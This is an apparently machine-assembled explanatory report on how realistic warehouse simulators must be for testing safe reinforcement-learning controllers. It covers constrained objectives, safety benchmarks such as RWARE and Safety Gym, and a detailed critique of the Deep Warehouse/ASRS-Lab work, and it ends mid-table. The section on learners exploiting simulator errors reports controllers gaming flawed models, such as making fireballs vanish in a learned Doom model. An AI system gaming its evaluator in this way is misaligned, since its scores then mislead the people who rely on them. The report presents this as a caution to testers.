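# Warehouse Simulators for Safe Reinforcement Learning: How Realistic They Need to Be

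## Why learning controllers are tried out in simulated warehouses

A warehouse simulator is a computer program that imitates the floor plan, robots, stock and incoming orders of an automated warehouse. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Errors are expensive in a real warehouse, where a robot that is still learning may drive into other robots, drop goods or block an aisle. It can also injure anyone working on the same floor. Researchers therefore train it in a simulated warehouse and usually test it there too.

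A learning controller is a rule, usually a neural network here, that chooses the next action for one robot or a whole fleet using data from the sensors and the order system. Researchers mostly call this rule a policy.

### Three kinds of automated warehouse

In cube storage, goods lie in bins stacked directly on top of one another inside a frame, with no aisles between the stacks. Robots drive along a square grid on top of the frame and lift the bins out (AutoStore, *Solution FAQs*). To reach a bin deep in a stack, a robot first has to remove the ones above it. Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2019) study this kind of site in *Towards Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Industry-near Environments*. They call the robots taxis, which collect goods and bring them to delivery points spread over the surface. People normally stay off the grid, so the likely harm is damage and stoppages from robots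 hitting one another or the edge.

Other warehouses keep their shelves on the floor and send robots to fetch them. A robot drives under a shelf, lifts it, carries it to a workstation where a person picks out the items, and then puts the shelf back. *SOAR* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes four linked decisions in such a system: which shelf and workstation should serve an order, which shelf a robot picks up next, where it delivers the shelf, and where the shelf goes afterwards. An empty robot can take a short cut beneath the stored shelves. The pickers stand at the workstations, away from most of the traffic. *SOAR* models the floor as a grid of cells, so this report's term "grid warehouse" covers this kind of system as well as cube storage.

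Driverless trucks and other mobile robots that share aisles with people pose a harder problem. Their usual software works out the robot's position on a stored map, plans a route, and follows it while steering around obstacles (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI for Intralogistics*). It treats an obstacle mostly as an occupied patch of floor, so it handles a pallet and a person tying a shoelace in much the same way, even though the person is about to stand up.

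Robots for this sort of work are now common. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, counted 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025, 21% more than the year before. The count gives little more than an order of magnitude, because it comes from a sample of 238 suppliers, which the federation does not scale up to the whole industry, and includes robots that work outside warehouses.

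### Learning from reward, with a limit on harm

For a single robot on a cube-storage grid, the *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed, the positions of the other robots, and the cell it has to reach. The *action* is its next move, such as accelerating or going left. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a number that the designers have assigned to outcomes they like or dislike. An *episode* is one complete task. *Towards safe reinforcement-learning in industrial grid-warehousing* (Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo, 2020) simulates a task in which the robot starts at an arbitrary position with an order to fetch something. The robot earns a reward for reaching the goods and a larger one for delivering them. Each move carries a significant risk of collision because there are so many other robots on the grid.

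Mathematically this is a Markov decision process. From state $s$ and action $a$ the warehouse passes to the next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which depends on nothing earlier. The controller $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the learning algorithm looks for the $\pi$ with the highest expected reward over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

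Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so a controller that maximises $J$ delivers quickly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery reward of 10 is worth about 6 at the start of the episode if it comes after 50 steps, and less than 4 if it comes after 100.

A robot in a hurry is not obviously a safe one. Designers can subtract a penalty for each collision, but a penalty is only a price: if hard driving brings in enough extra deliveries, the controller with the highest $J$ still collides. The constrained Markov decision process keeps harm in a separate account. Each step carries a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward, say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the problem becomes

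$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

(Some versions also discount the costs.) With this cost, setting $d = 0.01$ allows an average of at most one collision per hundred episodes, regardless of how many deliveries the controller makes.

The limit is weaker than it may look. It applies to an average, so a controller that gets through 999 episodes cleanly and collides ten times in the thousandth meets it exactly. It covers only what the designers put into the cost, so if the cost leaves out near misses, the controller may have any number of them. The average also depends on $P$, the behaviour of the environment. When $P$ belongs to a simulator, the inequality holds in the simulator but not necessarily in a real warehouse. Even when a paper calls its method "constrained", the cost may not count harm. Andersen and colleagues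 build their only constraint from the error of a model that predicts the next state, reasoning that an action with badly predicted consequences is probably dangerous.

Safety during training, while the controller is still changing, is separate from safety in operation, when the finished controller is at work. A limit $d$ on the final controller does not restrict how many robots earlier versions wreck. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that a constrained criterion gives no guarantee in the short term, because it is hard to begin inside the set of safe controllers, so they add a rule that steers exploration away from risky actions.

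Training a controller entirely in simulation removes almost all the safety risk of training, because a simulated collision breaks nothing. It does not by itself make the controller safe in operation, and a controller trained this way can be dangerous from its first hour at work. If the site lets the controller keep learning after installation, which Andersen and colleagues allow as an option, safety during training is again an unsolved problem.

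### Why not learn on the real floor

Algorithms that learn directly from experience, without first building a model of the warehouse, need millions of samples, as Andersen and colleagues note in their 2019 paper. A real robot making one decision per second would have to drive for 116 days without a break to collect ten million samples. A simulator running a thousand times faster than the real system, which is the speed Andersen and colleagues report for their simulator Deep Warehouse on one processor core, would generate the same experience in under three hours. A hundred real robots could collect it in little more than a day, but they would all be exploring at once.

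An ordinary learning algorithm learns that an action causes a collision by taking it, usually more than once, which can cause damage in a real warehouse. Rev Lebaredian, who runs simulation technology at the chip maker Nvidia, said that gathering all the necessary experience in the physical world is "too expensive, or dangerous" (TechTarget, 2026). Sometimes there are also too few real robots. Sigma Huang of the manufacturer Foxconn told TechTarget that a laboratory might own five robots but simulate 5,000 or 10,000.

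Experiments are also hard to repeat on a real warehouse floor. Wheels slip, batteries run down, workers step into aisles, and orders change from day to day, so one controller may do better than another only because it was tested on an easier morning. A working warehouse would not process the same orders repeatedly to make the comparison fair, but in a simulator the experimenter can fix the orders and random disturbances and run the same morning again. Tang and colleagues drew test problems from 31 days of records at a warehouse of the robotics company Geekplus and used them to compare their controller with many other methods.

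Simulated runs repeat so well partly because somebody has left out or scripted the awkward disturbances, which may well be what causes accidents. This is often a fair trade when comparing delivery times, but for a claim about collisions it may remove what is being studied.

### The controller that is already there

Most established sites already run on what Andersen and colleagues call an expert system, which combines hand-written if-else rules with conventional path-finding. Such a system has a safety advantage because an engineer can write limits directly into the rules. But it does not adapt, and a change to the site requires extensive retesting. Abi Hana and colleagues describe a similar problem with mobile robots, whose many interacting settings need retuning for each vehicle type and layout. This repeated testing and tuning, more than any failure of the existing controllers, is the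 commercial case for learning.

Learned controllers are measured against hand-written ones, which can be hard to beat. On the largest of the problems that Tang and colleagues drew from the Geekplus records, their learned controller had a makespan (the time until the last robot is done) of 828. A pair of simple rules that balances the load between workstations and sends each robot to the nearest job had a makespan of 917, and another pair of simple rules had one of 1,586. The learned controller's makespan was therefore either 10% or 48% shorter than the hand-written baseline's, depending on which pair is used as the baseline. The first pair also finished slightly ahead of a version that kept the same load balancing but used an older learned method to schedule the robots.

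On real hardware, conventional navigation software may still outperform learned controllers. Abi Hana and colleagues tested learned navigation on a physical robot in a research building fitted out as a warehouse. Their best learned controller reached its goal in 91.7% of trials over four scenarios, 8.3 percentage points behind the navigation software that the same robot uses in production. The comparison matters at least as much for safety, because a claim that a learned controller rarely collides is hard to judge without knowing how often the existing one collides on the same floor under the same load.

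Andersen and colleagues propose using records of the existing expert system at work to train a predictive model, a program that forecasts the next state and reward. The new controller is then trained inside that model, without touching the site. In *DeepFleet*, Amazon Robotics (2025) trained models on the recorded movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. Such records are valuable, but they cover only what happened under the controller that produced them. A cautious expert system that never lets two robots meet head-on leaves no data on head-on meetings, which a learned controller may well cause. Andersen and colleagues warn that a predictive model can collapse entirely in regions it has never observed.

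### What "realistic" means

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches reality. It is meaningful only for a specific real system and a specific aspect of that system. For example, a simulator can closely match the distances between shelves in one warehouse but poorly match how fast a loaded robot stops there. The same simulator's fidelity in these respects changes when it is compared with a different warehouse.

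Abi Hana and colleagues started with training software that moved the simulated robot by updating its position directly, which leaves out how motors and wheels respond to a command. They replaced this with physics-based controllers, which changed the fidelity of the vehicle's motion but not of the floor plan. They add that images, physics and sensor noise never match reality exactly, and each of these could be good enough or not. When *AI-Driven Digital Twin Framework for Warehouse Logistics Automation Optimization* (2026) describes a digital twin as a "high-fidelity" replica of warehouse operations, a reader with a safety question still has to ask which aspects the term covers.

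Two further terms describe what a simulator models. An industry-near simulator resembles a class of industrial system without being fitted to any one site. Andersen and colleagues apply the term to Deep Warehouse and its successor, ASRS-Lab, but don't formally define it. A digital twin imitates one particular site and stays up to date using data from it. According to TechTarget, a digital twin consists of a real object or process, a virtual representation of it, and data that link the two.

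The data link from the real site is the easiest part of a digital twin to leave out. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026), a paper on a simulation platform that includes tools for building digital twins, mentions a project in which a simulator sent commands to a real robot arm that sorted microscope slides. No sensor data came back, and the simulator took the positions of objects from a prepared spreadsheet. If someone had nudged a slide, the simulator would still have shown it in its old position. People also use "digital twin" loosely for any careful replica of a particular building. Such a replica may be excellent on the day of the survey, but it goes out of date as the building changes unless data from the site keep correcting it.

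In simulated trials by Abi Hana and colleagues, a controller's success rate varied with the site. Over 640 episodes in each environment, the same controller reached its goal without collision or timeout in 58% of episodes in a generic office, 85% in a generic warehouse with several racks, and 82% in a digital twin of the team's own building. No one could have predicted the 82% from the generic results alone. But that figure also comes from simulation, and it covers only one arrangement of 22 pallets, dollies, vehicles and other objects on the floor. A digital twin can also map a real building exactly and still model braking less accurately than an industry-near simulator with an invented layout.

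How realistic a simulator needs to be depends on the claim it is used to support. Suppose that on the real floor controller A collides twice per thousand operating hours and controller B four times, but simulated robots brake so well that half of all collisions disappear. In simulation, A then collides once per thousand hours and B twice. A buyer who wants the safer controller still picks correctly, but a safety officer who reports A's simulated rate understates the real one by half. Even the buyer is a little lucky that the braking error affects both controllers equally. If most of B's collisions come from late braking and most of A's from blocked sensors, the unrealistic brakes could remove nearly all of B's collisions and hardly any of A's, and the buyer would choose the wrong controller.

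## How a warehouse simulator differs from a game used as a benchmark

The unrealistic brakes in the last example can mislead a buyer because real brakes behave differently. A game has no real counterpart, so if a controller scores 400 points in the Atari game Breakout, that score is exact. When a simulated fleet delivers 400 bins in an hour, that number is a prediction about a physical fleet, and it can be wrong.

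The same program can be a game or a simulator, depending on how people use it. RWARE, a small simulated warehouse, is in effect a game when researchers use it only to rank learning algorithms by their scores. It becomes a simulator when someone uses those scores to draw conclusions about a real warehouse. Safety benchmarks, a third kind of test bed, are artificial worlds for testing whether a learning algorithm can keep harm below a limit.

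| | Games | Safety benchmarks | Warehouse simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the truth | The game's own rules | The benchmark's own rules and cost count | A real warehouse, which the simulator may get wrong |
| What a failure costs | Points or a life | Units of cost | Nothing in simulation; damage, stoppage or injury on site |
| Can the world be reset? | Yes, at once | Yes, at once | The simulator yes; the site only through recovery work |
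| Does the world pause while the controller computes? | Usually, in research use | Usually | Usually in simulation, never on site |
| Who else acts | Opponents or teammates | Often nobody, sometimes other robots | Other robots, pickers, technicians, customers placing orders |
| What changes after training | Nothing, unless someone updates the game | Nothing, unless the tester changes the task | Layout, stock, order mix, wear, software |
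| Is safety scored apart from reward? | Rarely | Yes | It varies; not in RWARE or Storehouse |

### One collision, in a game and on a warehouse floor

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) includes a cooperative game in which simulated robots spread out over a set of landmarks, and each robot loses 1 point for every collision. If a warehouse game had the same penalty and awarded 1 point per delivery, a controller that drove aggressively, crashed once and made two extra deliveries would finish 1 point ahead. In many games, the crash would also end the episode, and a new one would start within milliseconds with undamaged robots.

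The same crash on a real cube-storage grid might happen in a zone where 20 robots each handle 15 orders an hour (all numbers here are invented for illustration). The protective layer stops all of them for 30 minutes while a technician retrieves the two that collided, so the zone loses capacity for 150 orders. One of the two then spends two 16-hour working days in repair, which removes capacity for another 480. The total loss is capacity for 630 orders, plus the cost of parts.

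A designer could raise the penalty from 1 point to 630. That would be the right penalty for this particular crash, but not for one that happens in the busiest week of the year or injures the technician. The game would also still restart after a crash, so the training data would never include the half hour that follows, when a dead robot blocks a cell, the other robots queue around the closed zone and a backlog builds up. The controller would face these conditions, in which another collision is most likely, for the first time at the real site.

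### The case for games

Games take little computing power to run, anyone can repeat an experiment exactly, and laboratories can compare results because they all use the same game. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) credits the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of Atari games for testing learning programs, with supporting the development of deep Q-learning, one of the methods that started the current wave of research.

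Per-Arne Andersen, the first author of the Deep Warehouse papers, argues in his thesis that some games also share simultaneous action and hidden information with industrial settings. In the strategy game StarCraft, for example, both players give orders at the same time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Chess has neither feature. In a warehouse, the other robots move while a robot moves, and its sensors cannot detect what is behind the next stack. A learning algorithm that cannot cope with hidden opponents in StarCraft is a doubtful candidate for a crowded warehouse grid, so such games are useful for ruling out weak methods early.

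The main objection to using games as benchmarks is that they reward learning through failure. Andersen and colleagues raise it themselves and conclude that mission-critical systems should avoid methods that learn this way. Training in a simulator answers most of this objection, but it still partly applies to how researchers choose algorithms. If a benchmark reports only the final score, an algorithm that crashed 100,000 times before reaching 95 points ranks above one that crashed 100 times and reached 94. The second would be a better choice for a warehouse where the controller keeps learning after installation.

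### Benchmarks that count harm separately

AI Safety Gridworlds, which Leike and colleagues published in 2017, is a set of small two-dimensional worlds. Each world has a second score, hidden from the learner, that measures whether a controller that earns a high reward also does what the designers wanted.

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, gives the learner a measure of the harm it does. A simulated robot drives across a flat surface towards a goal and earns reward for getting closer. As *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the goal task, the robot incurs a cost of 1 when it hits a hazard or a pillar, and the program returns that cost separately from the reward. This is the simplest form of the constrained Markov decision process from the previous section. Ji and colleagues took over maintaining these environments in 2023 and extended them as Safety-Gymnasium,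 which includes tasks with several robots. *SB-TRPO* (2025) used Safety-Gymnasium to test a new algorithm.

CRAX, a 2026 successor by Tomilin and colleagues, runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor, which makes training up to 200 times faster than in comparable benchmarks on ordinary processors. It has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Some of the safety violations it counts have an obvious counterpart in a warehouse, such as hitting an obstacle, exceeding a speed limit or leaving a permitted area, but others, such as a spider-like robot putting the wrong leg on the ground, do not. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe-learning methods and found that none was best across all tasks.

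The meaning of "safe" in such results depends on the threshold used. Tomilin and colleagues call a controller safe if its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. If the cost is 1 for each time step in contact with an obstacle, a controller that spends 24 steps of every episode in contact still counts as safe. *SB-TRPO* sets the tolerance at zero, which is closer to what a warehouse would want, but it considers every method with a safety probability of at least 50% when it picks out the one with the best reward. Both choices are reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, which requires tasks that current algorithms can partly solve. But a safety claim about robots that cites a method as "100% safe" in such a comparison must also state the threshold.

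*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) extends the separate cost to operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Two earlier collections, OR-Gym and SustainGym, handle a broken constraint by ending the episode or subtracting from the reward. SafeOR-Gym also reports an explicit cost, so a user can see whether a plan scored high by breaking constraints.

### RWARE and Storehouse

RWARE (Multi-Robot Warehouse) looks much more like a warehouse than anything in Safety Gym. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* as a grid warehouse where robots fetch shelves. A robot can turn, move forward, or load and unload a shelf. It observes only the 3 × 3 cells around it and earns a reward only when it completes a delivery, so an untrained robot moving at random may go a very long time without earning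 anything. The standard floors range from 10 × 11 to 16 × 29 cells. Agents Lab, the group that built RWARE, reports in the post *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments* that a learning program can solve the easiest versions in a couple of hours.

For a safety claim, the important detail is what happens when two robots try to enter the same cell. According to the documentation for version 2.0.0, PyPI's *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)*, the program resolves collisions to keep as many robots moving as possible. If several robots try to enter one cell, it will "prioritise the one that also blocks others", and otherwise it picks one arbitrarily. The others presumably stay where they are. The documentation mentions no crash, damage or penalty, and the only reward is 1 point per delivery.

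When two robots in RWARE try to enter the same cell, the simulator decides which one gets it, so they cannot collide there however badly their controller drives. Any controller, even one that moves at random, will score zero on a test that counts these collisions. A robot that charges into a contested cell loses at most a little time, while one that holds back always loses time, so training gives the controller no reason to be careful and may even teach it not to be. On a real warehouse floor, nothing decides which robot gets the cell, so both can enter it and collide.

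RWARE still suits the question it was built for, which is whether several learners can coordinate when rewards are rare, and researchers were still using it for that in 2025. Before using any simulator to test collision avoidance, it is worth running a controller that deliberately steers straight at the nearest robot. If no collisions are recorded, the simulator cannot test collision avoidance.

*Storehouse* (Cestero, Metelli and colleagues, 2022) models a rectangular store with entry points, delivery points and randomly timed orders. The controller chooses a cell, and the forklift is there one step later, regardless of the distance. The simulator therefore omits travel time and braking, and with them most of what makes traffic dangerous, so it can help to compare storage rules but not to study collisions. It does record "violations", but these are breaches of the first-in, first-out rule,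 under which the oldest stock should leave first. An invalid move, such as trying to stack one item on another, brings a reward of −1. Standing idle while goods are waiting brings −0.9, so the penalty for attempting a forbidden move is only 0.1 larger than for doing nothing.

Newer test beds fill some of these gaps. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) includes a version of RWARE with continuous motion, which its developers have run in simulation and on small real robots. However, each robot observes the positions of all the others, which removes the restricted view that made RWARE hard. In JaxRobotarium's game of tag, the settings give collisions a weight of zero and switch on a barrier function, a filter that alters commands to keep robots apart. The filter may therefore be the only reason a run under those settings has no collisions.

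In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise existing warehouse simulators for leaving out differences in how robots move and random failures in carrying out commands. Their simulator, WareRover, adds limits on motion, a changing stream of orders and procedures for recovering from faults. They report that leading algorithms often falter under these conditions. This is good evidence that results from simpler simulators do not carry over to harder ones, but weaker evidence about any real warehouse, because a simulator can include failures and still produce them at the wrong rate.

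A warehouse simulator that logs collisions is more useful here than one that rules them out. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) reports eight runs of a path-finding program called CGAR with 16 robots on an invented layout, none of which logged a collision. Eight runs is a small sample, but the simulator could have recorded a collision. Each robot completed 16.98 orders per hour, which the paper describes as on par with real warehouses of similar fleet size. That is true of the warehouse with 17 robots, where the rate was 16.39, but the warehouses with 13 and 19 robots had rates of 14.73 and 14.18, so the invented layout's rate was 15% and 20% higher. The simulation is therefore accurate enough for a rough idea of how CGAR performs, but not for planning the capacity of a particular site.

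### A checklist from real-world reinforcement learning

In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester listed nine difficulties that keep reinforcement learning controllers out of real systems. The list works well as a set of questions to ask about a test bed.

Its eighth and ninth items, real-time decisions and delays, are easy to miss because most simulators pause while the controller computes. At 2 metres per second, a robot whose controller needs 150 milliseconds has moved 30 centimetres before the command arrives, so it is acting on an outdated picture of the floor. *LIBERO-Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms that handle moving objects, accounts for this by measuring each controller's computing time beforehand and advancing the simulated world by that amount before the action takes effect. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment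 and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) notes that even in high-fidelity simulators such as Isaac Sim, delays in sensing and control can still differ from those in the real system.

| Challenge | What it means in a warehouse | How the test beds above handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from recorded data alone | Only the old controller's records exist | RWARE and CRAX normally train by direct trial and error |
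| Learning from few samples | Real robots produce experience slowly | CRAX experiments use 500 million steps, or 16 years at one step per second |
| Many continuous measurements and commands | Speeds, distances, steering | Present in Safety-Gymnasium; RWARE has a few fixed moves |
| Safety limits | Collisions, closed zones | Safety Gym and its successors count them |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Blocked sensors, worn wheels, a new layout | RWARE limits the view, but its rules stay the same |
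| Unclear or competing goals | Speed against stock age or urgent orders | Storehouse reports three measures but trains on one reward |
| Operators who want explanations | A technician asks why a robot stopped | None of them tests this |
| Decisions in real time | The floor keeps moving | *LIBERO-Dynamic* tests it, for robot arms |
| Delays in sensors, motors or rewards | Late position data, slow brakes | RWARE has late rewards, but no sensor or motor delays |

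No test bed here covers every row, but each only needs to cover the rows that the tester's claim depends on. A claim about which of two algorithms learns faster from old records depends heavily on the first row and hardly at all on the last, while a claim about collisions at crossings depends heavily on the last row and only slightly on the first. If the test bed doesn't cover a row the claim depends on, the tester needs either another simulator or a narrower claim.

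### When the learner exploits the simulator's errors

So far, a simulator's errors have been gaps that a tester might overlook. Training makes them worse, because a learning algorithm searches for whatever raises its score. Write $J(\pi)$ for the reward that controller $\pi$ would earn in the real system and $e(\pi)$ for the simulator's error about that controller. The simulated score is then

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

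The algorithm optimizes only $\hat{J}$, the simulator's estimate of a controller's performance. It can raise $\hat{J}$ by finding a better controller or by finding one whose performance the simulator overestimates, and it cannot distinguish between the two. A simulator error that is rare under ordinary driving can therefore become common after training.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber documented a clear case of a controller exploiting flaws in the model it was trained in. Their task came from a research version of the shooting game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs and the player dodges sideways, scoring one point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded random play, trained a predictive model on the recordings, and then trained a controller entirely inside that model. In early experiments, the controller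 found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing and sometimes made a fireball disappear as it was forming, which doesn't work in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied how much randomness the model added to its predictions. With very little, the controller survived about 2,086 steps in the model but about 193 in the actual game, slightly fewer than the 210 steps survived by a player moving at random. With more randomness, the loopholes became unreliable, and a controller that managed only 918 steps in the model survived 1,092 in the game. Of the five settings they tried, the one with the highest score in the model had the lowest score in the game. They could measure this difference accurately because their model imitated a game with an exact score. A warehouse operator who trained a controller in the same way would have to run it in the real warehouse to discover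 such a difference.

Dodging fireballs is a form of collision avoidance, so the game example is relevant to warehouses. RWARE's priority rule could also offer a loophole. It gives a contested cell to the robot that is blocking others, so a controller might learn to send robots through crossings one directly behind another. In physics-based simulators, the calculation of contact between bodies is a likely source of loopholes. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) audits such contact artifacts in robot benchmarks.

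A tester can catch some of these exploits with little effort by watching recordings of the highest-scoring runs, where a vanishing fireball or two overlapping robots would be easy to see. Running the finished controller in a second, independently written simulator catches others, because a trick that relies on one program's contact rule will often fail under a different rule. This second test will not catch an error that both programs share, such as treating brakes as equally effective on clean and dusty floors.

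## A published example examined: Deep Warehouse and ASRS-Lab

Andersen and colleagues at the University of Agder in Norway built the simulator Deep Warehouse in 2019 and followed it in 2020 with ASRS-Lab (automated storage and retrieval system). They used ASRS-Lab to test the claim that a robot causes far fewer catastrophes while it learns if it first practises inside a model trained on records of the existing controller. The claim does not cover safety in operation. They published the method, the formulas and many of the numbers, so outsiders can check how well the evidence supports the claim.

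### The simulated grid

Both simulators show a cube-storage grid from above, with taxis driving between pickup and delivery points. In ASRS-Lab, a scheduling system assigns the orders. A taxi receives rewards for reaching and delivering goods, and a negative reward for entering a catastrophic state. The authors don't list these states, but they name collisions with other taxis and with the edge of the grid as the main danger. In Deep Warehouse, the feedback depends on how long the taxi takes.

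A taxi has two sets of controls. With the discrete set, it can raise or lower its thrust or move in any direction, including diagonally. With the continuous set, each of these commands is a number between 0 and 1, which is much harder to learn. The 2020 paper trains deep Q-networks, which in their standard form can only choose from a fixed list of actions, so its experiments presumably used the discrete controls. Unlike most test beds, the simulator can also run actions asynchronously to its main loop, so the simulation can continue while the controller computes.

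The diagonal moves may not match how robots move at a particular site. Mitterer, Senger and Lehmann (2025), in *A Deep Q-learning Approach for Bin Relocation*, simulate an AutoStore-type storage system, where the robot drives only along rows and columns. Their robot has a speed of 3.1 metres per second and an acceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared. If it brakes as hard as it accelerates, it needs $3.1^2/(2 \times 0.8) \approx 6$ metres to stop. The Agder papers give no speeds or braking distances for their taxis, and a claim about collisions on a real grid would need both.

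The simulators' great strength is speed. Deep Warehouse produced 1 million samples per second during training on a high-performance computing system.

The code for cair's *Deep Warehouse* (2019) is free to use, and its example program sets up a 30 × 30 grid, three containers deep, with five delivery points and 20 robots. A tester could steer one robot straight at its neighbour and see whether the simulator logs a collision, a check that RWARE would fail.

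### Learning inside a predictive model

The learning method is the Dreaming Variational Autoencoder, or DVAE. Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2018), in *The Dreaming Variational Autoencoder for Reinforcement Learning Environments*, first developed it for games. The 2020 version has four steps:

1. The existing controller, a hand-written expert system, runs the warehouse as usual while a program stores every state, action, reward and next state.
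2. A neural network learns from these records to predict the next state and reward. One part of it, the variational autoencoder, compresses each state into a few numbers. For a single taxi on an empty grid, two numbers are enough, one for its row and one for its column. A second part reads a sequence of compressed states and works out what comes next, and a decoder turns the result back into a full state and a reward.
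3. A deep Q-network practises inside this predictive model. It estimates, for each available action, how much reward will follow. Starting from a recorded state, it picks an action, receives a predicted next state and reward, picks again, and continues for a fixed number of steps called the horizon.
4. The trained controller gradually takes over in the environment itself, at a pace that depends on how often it enters catastrophic states. It can keep learning there, and it is meant to avoid actions whose outcome the predictive model predicts badly.

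During the first three steps, only the old controller drives real robots, so the site is no more dangerous than before. The new risk begins with the fourth step, where the risk formula applies.

### The printed risk formula

Andersen and colleagues score each available action for risk as follows:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = w\,H(s,a) - (1-w)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[G]}{\max_{a}\left|\mathbb{E}[G]\right|}$$

$G$ is the total discounted reward that follows the action, and dividing by the largest absolute value puts the fraction between −1 and 1. $H$ is entropy, a measure of randomness, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. An action therefore counts as risky if it involves a lot of randomness or a poor expected reward. The score then joins the controller's own preference $\pi(a \mid s)$ in a utility, which decides the robot's choice:

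$$U(s,a) = \alpha\,\text{Risk}(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

A higher $\alpha$ is supposed to make the robot more cautious, but the plus sign in front of the risk gives riskier actions a higher utility.

The idea comes from a 2005 workshop paper by Edith Law and others. In a master's thesis with the same title, Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, defines the utility with the opposite sign:

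$$U(s,a) = p\,\bigl(1-\text{Risk}(s,a)\bigr) + (1-p)\,Q(s,a)$$

Here $p$ has the same role as $\alpha$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the long-term value of the action. Suppose a safe action has a risk of 0.1 and a dangerous one a risk of 0.9, while $\pi$ and $Q$ are 0.5 for both. With $p = 0.99$, Law's formula gives the safe action a utility of 0.896 and the dangerous one 0.104. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the formula printed in 2020 gives the safe action 0.104 and the dangerous one 0.896.

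The term for badly predicted outcomes has the same problem. It is half the squared distance between the predicted and the actual next state. Researchers call this curiosity because other methods reward a robot for seeking such surprises. Andersen and colleagues write that they negate this effect, yet their printed formula adds the term, multiplied by $\alpha$, to the utility. Both signs are probably misprints, because failures in the experiments became rarer as $\alpha$ rose, which is hard to explain if the program drew taxis towards danger. Anyone who rebuilds the method from the paper has to reverse both signs, and should check the original program before relying on the published results.

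Two other changes from Law's definition look deliberate. Law measures the randomness of an action's outcomes, while the 2020 paper uses the entropy of the controller's choices. By the paper's measure, a taxi that picks at random between two harmless moves has high entropy, and one that always takes the same dangerous turn has none. Law also uses the expected immediate reward, because an action can look good in the long term and still be fatal in the short term. The 2020 formula uses the long-term reward in both places, so a move with a small chance of a crash and many deliveries afterwards may not be rated as risky.

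At the most cautious setting, $w$ is 0.01, so 99% of the weight in the risk score falls on expected reward. If we correct the sign and ignore the curiosity term, the robot mostly takes the action with the highest expected reward and explores very little, so we would expect it to fail less often. Andersen and colleagues report that high caution slows learning and can leave the controller stuck with a mediocre solution.

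Prediction error also cannot prevent the first bad surprise of each kind, because the robot can compare a prediction with the actual outcome only after it has acted. It can then learn to avoid similar actions.

### Treating untried actions as unsafe

While the existing controller drives, it provides evidence about only the action it takes in each state. Andersen and colleagues treat every other action in that state as unsafe until the controller takes it there.

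Permitting only actions that appear in the records has several advantages as a default. A site owner who has only records has no evidence that an untried action is harmless, and safety engineers usually put the burden of proof on whoever wants to try it. No one has to list the forbidden actions, and the set of permitted actions grows with the records.

But an expert system made of if-else rules tends to do the same thing whenever it is in the same state. With about ten discrete actions available, one would be labeled safe in each state and the other nine unsafe, however long the recording ran. A controller that strictly obeyed these labels could only copy the expert system, but the owner installed the controller to outperform it.

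The labels can also mark dangerous actions as safe. An expert system may drive fast towards a crossing because it always brakes one step later. The fast approach is then labelled safe, though it is safe only if braking follows, and a learned controller may copy the approach without the braking. An action that causes a collision once in 10,000 attempts will probably also look safe if the records contain only 500 attempts.

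A third problem is that exact states hardly ever recur. There are roughly $4 \times 10^{40}$ ways to place 20 identical taxis on a 30 × 30 grid, even before counting their speeds and orders. The neural network therefore has to determine which states are similar enough to share a label, and the method's safety depends on how well it does this. Andersen and colleagues allow engineers to help by entering known dangers directly, such as the edge of the grid, which doesn't move.

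### What the experiments measured

In the 2019 test, Andersen and colleagues put 20 taxis on a 30 × 30 grid, all running the same controller, and averaged the results of 12 trials. They compared DVAE-2, a second version of the method, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and DQN (deep Q-network), two standard algorithms that learn without a predictive model. In 150,000 steps, DVAE-2 completed more tasks than either and needed less experience. This is reasonable evidence about learning speed, particularly because DVAE-2 used PPO internally with the same settings, so the predictive model was the main difference between DVAE-2 and PPO.

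The result is not evidence about safety, because the score only counted completed tasks. Andersen and colleagues add that a controller handling 300 packages would beat many hand-written ones, but they did not include a hand-written controller in the comparison. The advantage over DQN also depended on the task, since DQN did better in Deep Line Wars, a strategy game the group had made earlier.

The 2020 experiments did count failures. Andersen and colleagues defined a failure as a negative reward during training and averaged 100 trials of 1,000 episodes for each environment. They compared DQN and PPO with DVAE at three settings:

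| Setting | Risk aversion $\alpha$ | Entropy weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.3 |
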